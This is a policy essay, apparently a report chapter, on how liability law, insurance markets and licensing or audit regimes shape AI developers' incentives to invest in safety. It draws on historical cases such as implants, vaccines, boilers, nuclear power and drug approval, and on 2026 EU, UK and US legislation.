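Medical implants provide an example of excessive liability. In the 1980s a small company, Vitek, sold jaw implants containing Teflon bought from DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents from each implant. DuPont won nearly every case, but it and other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' patenting of such materials did not change significantly.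 In 1998 Congress shielded material suppliers from most of these suits.

Because Vitek couldn't pay the people harmed by its jaw implant, they turned to DuPont, its rich supplier. The same could happen in AI if a small company built a harmful product on someone else's model and then failed. A frontier developer has more control over its model than DuPont had over the implant, and it earns far more from each sale, so it has the ability and the incentive to improve its product. A cloud company or a seller of training data is more like DuPont and might leave the market instead.

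American makers of small aircraft also blamed lawsuits for the fall in their deliveries, from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. That year Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986, then resumed production. Demand had also fallen for other reasons, so liability explains only part of the decline.

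Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to study how liability affects safety. They found that once an aircraft's owner could no longer sue the manufacturer, the aircraft became less likely to have an accident, and owners and pilots took more care. The right to sue had apparently made them less cautious. But a manufacturer can do little about an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so liability could still make new designs safer. AI developers can often update or withdraw a model after release, which makes it more reasonable to hold them responsible for old products.

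Vaccines are the hardest case for Weil's reply. In the early 1980s many American parents sued the makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, claiming it had caused brain damage. Later research largely failed to support the claim. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), two of the three domestic makers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. The price of a dose rose from less than a dollar in 1982 to more than $11 in 1986, mostly to cover liability. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault.

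The vaccine's makers were liable for harms, including some that it probably did not cause, but they could not charge for most of its benefits, partly because vaccinated children protect others who never paid. Liability improved products where makers controlled the danger, could predict the damages and earned enough to cover them. It drove out suppliers that earned little from a risky use, or that faced huge claims which better design could not prevent. Most commercial AI resembles the first group in its profits, but an AI system that screens patients cheaply in poor countries might resemble the vaccine.

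### The new European rules

European lawmakers have extended liability for defective products rather than adopt a scheme like Weil's. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024). The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years.

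A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. This standard is stricter than negligence but milder than Weil's proposal, under which a developer could be liable even if its system had no defect.

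Several provisions deal directly with the problem of proof:

- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
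- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption, but it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. It also remains fully liable when a third party, such as a hacker, helped cause the damage. If a specialist builds a medical product around a defective model, the specialist and the model's developer can each be liable for the whole loss. Each therefore has less reason to leave safety to the other, which is the behaviour that made weak standards backfire in Laufer and colleagues' model.

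Any individual may sue under the directive, including a bystander who never used the product. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. But companies can't claim, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the directive does not cover purely financial loss. So a company can't claim under it when an AI agent breaks into its servers, and a pensioner can't claim for money lost to a fraudster who used an AI-generated voice. The directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

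Two defences may matter a good deal to frontier developers. A developer is not liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, which could exclude accidents during testing. It is also not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers will probably use this second defence often, because nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned, though claimants can answer that a known type of failure was discoverable. National governments may remove this second defence for particular products on public-interest grounds. The European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability that might have filled some gaps, and members of the European Parliament are now divided over reviving the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

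Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), only Hungary and Croatia had finished about two months before the deadline. Another 12 had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and safety authorities. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) records that Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, although its government had promised to meet the deadline. Under general EU law, a claimant can't rely directly on a directive against a private company, so victims in late countries will mostly have to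 use the old rules.

### Italy, Britain and the United States

Italy has gone further in making claims easier to prove. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, applies to any civil claim for damage from the use of an AI system, though it creates no new strict liability. Judges can order disclosure of logs and risk documents, and can treat the claimant's allegations as admitted if a party refuses without good reason. If the damage derives from a breach of the EU's AI Act, judges presume that the breach caused it. According to Mondaq, certified compliance with the Act does not by itself protect a developer, and victims can sue the developer's liability insurer directly. The presumption will have limited effect at first, because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

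In Britain, the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI systems should count as products. The Commission is taking comments until 14 January 2027 and expects to publish a final report in late 2027, according to its *Product liability* page, so any new law is some way off. One proposal, which has no counterpart in the EU directive, covers cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The defendant would have to either rebut a presumption of defect or accept the defect and pay damages starting at 50 per cent, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* In the running example, where safety prevents $300 million of harm, damages at half the loss would leave a developer about equally well off whether or not it took care.

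American courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would change that for AI systems. In October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack but did not build in reasonable safeguards. Operators who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable. The threat of prison could deter managers of a firm that is too poor to pay damages. But "reasonable safeguards" is a negligence standard, so a developer could still release a dangerous agent after taking the usual precautions.

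Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, and the bill addresses that central weakness of the market. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but Democrats will then control both chambers and are preparing AI legislation that includes company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto, since their majorities will be 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

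## Can insurers make safety pay?

When a company loses a lawsuit over an accident, its insurer usually pays. Liability insurers make about 90 per cent of all payments to tort victims, according to an estimate in Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). An insured developer pays the expected damages in the payoff condition as a yearly premium, so safety work saves it money only if the insurer charges careful developers less.

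### Premiums, inspections and moral hazard

In the last section's example of strict liability, $150 million of safety work cuts the yearly harm from $400 million to $100 million, and every victim recovers the full loss. This section adds an insurer that pays all the claims and charges a premium equal to the claims it expects. The table shows each developer's total yearly cost in millions of dollars, including the safety work.

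| Cover | Careless developer | Careful developer | Gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Full, premium matches each developer's risk | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Full, premium reflects half the difference in risk | 325 | 325 | 0 |
| Full, same premium for both | 250 | 400 | −150 |

If the insurer can't tell the two developers apart, it charges both $250 million, and the careful one's $150 million of spending doesn't lower its premium. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears the loss. Even perfect pricing only restores the incentive developers would have without insurance. To reduce harm further, an insurer has to correct some mistake that developers would otherwise make.

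Insurers have tools besides the premium. A deductible leaves the customer to pay the first part of each loss. An insurer can also inspect the customer, demand particular precautions, reject claims from customers who ignored them, or refuse to sell a policy. American car insurers jointly fund crash tests. Trout cites a study in which American drivers became 30 per cent safer when they let their insurer monitor them in return for possible discounts.

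The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue think insurers often regulate risk better than governments do. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. In the Cato Institute's *how insurance substitutes regulation*, a short version of their argument, Ben-Shahar and Logue write that government officials' pay doesn't depend on results and that officials generally have no better information than anyone else.

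### Trout's two steps

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents and would gain from a larger market, though he says it did not pay for his research. To judge an insurance market, he first looks for reasons why customers would take too little care without insurance, since insurers can only improve on behaviour that falls short. He then asks whether insurers have the means and the motive to improve that behaviour by more than moral hazard worsens it.

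He expected judgment-proof firms to be the main problem in frontier AI and was surprised to find that they were not. He estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, an amount Alphabet or Microsoft could pay from its own funds. He was less sure that Anthropic could, but its valuation, then about $60 billion, has since risen more than twentyfold.

Other problems seemed larger to Trout, including the race for market share. Safety research is expensive at the start, and rivals can copy the results. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, so each is tempted to rely on the others' caution. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident about disasters they have never experienced. These problems matter most for rare catastrophes that harm strangers. Customers already punish a developer whose model invents facts, so Trout sees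 little case for making insurance against such errors compulsory.

His second step gives a more mixed answer. Insurers do more to prevent losses when they have a few large customers rather than millions of small ones, and when a single claim could be so large that learning from experience would cost too much. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. But a liability insurer can also save money by helping its customer hide evidence of carelessness, which is why Trout wants liability to be clear and strict. To win business, competing insurers may set premiums too low. Insurers also struggle to price dangers nobody has foreseen, though they price known ones fairly well.

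Trout concludes that the law should require the few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One specialized insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through an insurer they own, known as a pure captive. Trout doesn't expect such a market to form without a mandate, because overconfident firms buy too little insurance.

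Premium discounts would give developers little incentive to do safety work under this plan. In the earlier example, $150 million of safety work removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of $1 trillion in harm. The expected claims on a $20 billion policy are $20 million a year, so the insurer could offer a discount of no more than $20 million. The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover. If a developer may not operate without cover, the insurer can in effect act as a private licensing body by making the safety work a condition, and the developer's whole profit then depends on doing it.

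It is less clear that a mutual would use this power. Its owners would be the developers, who would have to spend $150 million to save their insurer $20 million. They would have reason to insist on the work only if they feared for the whole industry's reputation or expected a regulator to act if they didn't.

### Prevention or damage control?

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reject most of the case for regulation by insurance. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they argue that insurers' precautions mainly offset carelessness caused by insurance, which they call damage control. A deductible makes drivers more careful than they would be with full insurance, but not more careful than they would be with none.

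Several studies that Trout cites support the sceptics. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that car insurance made American drivers less careful. Baker and Griffith (2007) found that insurers of directors and officers often do little to prevent corporate misconduct. According to Talesh (2015), insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims concentrate on teaching them to avoid lawsuits rather than on making workplaces fairer.

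The best evidence on the other side comes from Texas, which began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds that would pay for cleaning up their wells. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that about 6 per cent of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply. This is a clear case of law changing which firms survive. But a company that issues such a bond can usually reclaim its payment from the producer, so bonds create less moral hazard than ordinary insurance.

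Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that nobody can sue has no reason to buy cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on the draft of the same name, criticises that draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause.

### Boilers

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. Its engineers examined each boiler and it refused to insure the dangerous ones, so customers paid for the inspection as much as for the cover.

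But nobody had to buy a policy. The company's magazine, *The Locomotive*, counted about 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and about 450 in 1905. The number of boilers had also grown quickly, so inspection may well have lowered the risk for each insured boiler, but voluntary insurance did not end the explosions. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then wrote binding rules for boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a national code that many states adopted. States also came to accept insurers' inspections as proof of compliance. The law thus extended the insurers' expertise to owners who would never have bought a policy.

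### Nuclear power

Utilities would not build reactors without accident insurance, which private insurers would not provide in full. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this. Operators bought $60 million of private insurance, the federal government promised another $500 million, and Congress capped total liability at $560 million. Today private insurers provide $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion.

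The act also channels liability, which means the operator's insurance pays for an accident no matter who caused it. Victims don't have to work out whether a valve maker or a control-room worker was at fault, and insurers have one party to inspect. Trout has proposed a similar rule for AI catastrophes, with developers in the operator's place. But a specialist who adapts a model would then have less reason to be careful with it.

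Insurance did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private companies, already covered the operator's liability and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Since 1975, operators had also been required to share the cost of one another's accidents, but they would pay only after a disaster, and they did little to police one another.

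After the accident they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them, and a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual insures only members of the institute, and the institute's inspections now affect their premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, and it is his main model for AI. He adds that the industry also had a federal regulator that could revoke licences. Another difference is that the mutual mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants, while an AI mutual would cover harm to others, where Trout himself says moral hazard is usually worse.

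### Cyber insurance

For years, insurers sold cyber policies based on short questionnaires. Then ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, became far more costly. Losses on standalone American cyber policies reached about 73 per cent of premiums in 2020, according to Fitch Ratings. Insurers began to demand backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. By 2022 losses had fallen to 43 per cent of premiums. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard.

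The improvement in the loss figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance cost 130 per cent more in late 2021 than a year earlier. If premiums double and losses stay the same, the ratio of losses to premiums halves, although no attacks have been prevented. Marsh later compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Customers that used automated tools to lock down their systems were nearly six times less likely to suffer an incident. Those that used multi-factor authentication, the control insurers had pushed hardest for, were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer one.

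Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) treat cyber insurance as a warning for AI insurance in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. They and Daniel Woods had earlier interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators and insurance specialists about what happens after a hack. Insurers often send in lawyers first. The lawyers control the investigation and discourage written reports, because a victim's lawyer might obtain them. The company then learns less about how the attackers got in, and the insurer learns less about which precautions work. An AI developer's insurer would be tempted to handle an accident the same way.

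David Sacks, a member of the White House's new task force on AI, has recently proposed that insurance could help enforce a voluntary agreement between AI companies on internal controls. If staff had reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives personally. The risk of losing cover would push executives to fix known problems, but it would also give them a reason to keep problems out of the records.

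### The market in 2026

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that this "silent" cover makes up more than 90 per cent of the total, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers can't charge for a risk they haven't noticed, so a business with a reckless AI agent pays the same premium as one with a careful agent, as the bottom row of the table shows.

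Insurers are now removing this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording for most American commercial policies, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
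- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a company's products and finished work.

Three large insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusion, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of requests for AI exclusions, and describes insurers as regulating AI by withdrawing coverage.

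An exclusion ends moral hazard because the business bears its own losses. Riedenstein expects this to make companies demand better safety standards from AI suppliers. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to the safest and most dangerous models, so a customer gets no discount for picking a safer one. The victim also gets nothing if a small business can't pay for the harm its AI does.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, though the limits are low. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. Its subsidiary HSB launched an AI liability policy for small and medium businesses in March 2026. QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they follow the Act's governance rules. Some other policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the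 customer can't explain, which could rule out most large models.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic warns in the registration statement for its share offering that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance didn't fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear certain losses for others without a limit. These indemnities can partly substitute for insurance, and they put the risk on the company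 that trains the model.

AIUC, Trout's employer, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Auditors test a company's agent against requirements such as security, reliability and data protection, and AIUC uses the results when it offers insurance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare the idea with Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded owners of safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

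### Does a safer model cost less to insure?

Before covering an AI system, insurers often run simulations to measure how often it makes mistakes. A system that makes fewer mistakes can presumably get better terms. But these tests mostly measure how often a system fails the business that uses it. No insurer appears to have published lower rates for frontier developers whose models are less likely to help an attacker or escape human control.

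*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends that insurers use scores from safety and performance tests when they set prices. Its many co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report explains that past claims are a poor guide because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims involve much less capable agents. Underwriters may also be too relaxed about AI risk. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed it adequately, but in another, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

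Today's policies are also too small for a discount to matter to a frontier developer. Trout assumes that American property and liability insurers charge on average 2 to 3 per cent of the amount they cover. At 3 per cent, a $50 million policy costs $1.5 million a year. Even if $150 million of safety work made that policy free, the developer would recover only 1 per cent of its spending each year. If the work halved the premium, the developer would need $10 billion of cover to save $150 million a year.

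Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. The greatest obstacle is that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could lead to thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but he worries about many such losses together. The risk of simultaneous losses gives insurers equally strong reasons to examine those three providers closely and to stay out of the market.

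### Government backstops

Some industry officials want the US government to pay for the largest AI losses. Terrorism insurance offers a precedent. After 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. In 2002 Congress agreed to share the cost of future attacks. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, and whatever it recovers later doesn't depend on how risky each insurer's customers were. Trout cites evidence that this made American insurers less careful than those in comparable foreign programmes.

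A free backstop for AI could have the same effect. Private insurers would have less reason to inspect developers for the disasters that matter most, and taxpayers would bear the loss. Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium that reflects their risk and spend some of the money on safety. Officials would then have to estimate how dangerous each developer's models are, which insurers have not yet managed to do.

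AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which governments could require for a licence. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a regular return. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors lose the money and it becomes available to pay for the damage, even if the developer is bankrupt. Investors would want a higher return from a developer they considered dangerous, so a careful developer would pay less for the same protection. But they might charge all developers a high rate, since they know even less than insurers about which models are safe.

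## What do licences, audits and approval before release reward?

Investors and insurers can't price the safety of a model they can't inspect. A government can require the developer to publish what it knows about the model's safety, pay an outsider to audit the model, or get approval before selling it. These requirements affect different terms of the payoff condition, so they reward different behaviour.

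### Four designs

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish safety plans and test results, or to report accidents. It doesn't restrict release, so a developer could publish an alarming report and release the model the same day. Disclosure rewards safety only if somebody acts on the information. Customers might switch to a safer rival, which raises m, or victims might use the documents as evidence against the developer in court, which raises q.

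A mandatory audit raises p, the chance that a violation leads to a fine. The auditor checks the developer's conduct against written requirements, such as a statute or the developer's own safety plan, so the audit rewards compliance even when those requirements are weak.

A power to block releases puts the income from a particular model at risk. Officials must notice a danger and gather evidence before using that power, and the developer may sell the model until they act. The developer gains by avoiding intervention, but earns nothing from safety work beyond what that requires.

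Licensing puts the burden of proof on developers, who may not sell (or, in the strictest version, train) a model until the regulator is satisfied. A developer that fails to get approval loses all its profit from that market, and its rivals have to wait for approval too. If the regulator can recognise unsafe products, it can keep them off the market without any action by buyers or courts. But a slow or timid regulator also keeps good products off the market.

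### Drugs

From 1938 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could block an unsafe new drug, but if it did nothing for 60 days the maker could start selling. FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey used this power to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress replaced the power to block with a licence. Makers now had to prove that a new drug worked, not only that it was safe, and wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

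The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 41 drugs containing new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using a model based on the earlier market, Peltzman estimated that the figure would have stayed near 41 without the law, so he attributed the entire fall to it. He found little sign that patients were wasting less money on useless drugs, and he put the net cost to consumers at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines.

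Critics replied that introductions of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, and that Peltzman's main measure counted a minor variant of an old drug the same as a breakthrough. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On that evidence, the American law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, which is a large effect but only part of the decline. Peltzman's finding about useless drugs is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's review of medicines it had cleared before 1962. By 1984 the agency had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

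Approval also helped the makers of good drugs. Ariel Katz argues in *Pharmaceutical Lemons* (2007) that doctors can't test medicines themselves, so without a trusted examiner they would discount honest and dishonest claims alike. With approval, companies could use proof of safety and benefit to sell their drugs. Safety beyond the required level remained harder to advertise, and for most companies approval was a cost of entering the market.

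### Aircraft

Aviation companies asked for federal rules in the 1920s because crashes were frightening away passengers and investors. Today the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify every new design, which typically takes five to nine years for a completely new type. The maker of an airliner must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is expected to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

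An individual airline gains little by exceeding the safety standard. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that a fatal crash cost an American airline's shareholders only about 1 per cent of their investment on average. But safety helped sell flying as a whole, and certification, despite lapses such as Boeing's 737 MAX, stopped any one manufacturer from skimping on safety at the others' expense. AI developers could benefit from certification in the same way if one company's disaster would frighten away every company's customers.

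### Reactors

Utilities gained much less from nuclear licensing. Electricity from a very safe reactor is the same as from any other plant, so customers had no reason to pay more for it. Coal plants needed no comparable proof of safety, although their air pollution kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. A strict licence for one technology can therefore help a more harmful substitute compete.

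The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, and no US reactor first proposed after that produced commercial power until Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in 2023. The two new Vogtle reactors were originally estimated at about $14 billion and cost more than $30 billion. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent over $500 million preparing its application for design approval, an amount few start-ups could raise before their first sale.

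But licensing does not explain all of this. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1970s, and utilities cancelled many orders. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision was a response to regulation, so the effect of regulation is hard to separate from other causes. South Korea also licenses reactors, yet *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that its costs fell over time. South Korea built similar designs repeatedly, while American companies kept changing theirs, partly because the rules changed during construction.

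### The AI rules already passed

No American law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Three states have passed disclosure laws, and one of them also requires an audit. The European Union requires developers to disclose information, test their models and reduce risks.

| Rule | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
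| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Similar documents; report incidents within 72 hours; disclose owners | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
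| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Similar documents; report incidents within 72 hours; annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | All developers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks, secure it and report incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

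The state laws concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York switched to this definition in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and reports required in New York and California as identical. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

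Each developer must write its own framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it protects its unreleased models from theft. New York and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own rules. This gives developers a reason to follow their rules, but also to write vague ones, which are less likely to lead to a fine.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Legislators cut the maximum in California's bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private individuals can't sue over violations, except for employees who suffer retaliation for reporting risks. New York and Illinois don't let the public sue under their acts either.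 A victim with an ordinary negligence claim could still use a developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence, and a large damages award might cost the developer far more than the fine. The California Governor's Office (2025) also says the state's technology department must recommend updates every year, and these could eventually make the law stricter.

Illinois's audit addresses a gap in the other two laws, since a state office that receives a framework can't easily tell whether engineers follow it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the auditor has to judge whether the developer substantially complied with the act, so a developer with a dangerous model can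 pass if it faithfully followed a poor framework.

Illinois also has something that looks like a licence but is in practice a registration fee with a small penalty for late payment. In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* barred large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement covering names, addresses and owners. Operating without one would cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

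The European rules are stricter. They presume that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and they require the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one accepted way to meet the duties. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking serious risks, and provide enough staff, money and computing power for this work.

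A licence makes it profitable for developers to do well on whatever the regulator tests. China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Regulators had registered 346 such services by March 2025. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content, so Chinese developers have become good at controlling what their models say about politics.

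### The bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The bill has three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
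|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual audit; register |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organization |

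The fines can reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so one violation that lasts a year could cost $365 million. In the running example, with a 0.2 probability of punishment, the expected fine would be $73 million, less than the $150 million that safety costs. Three simultaneous year-long violations would raise the expected fine to $219 million and make safety the cheaper choice.

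The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

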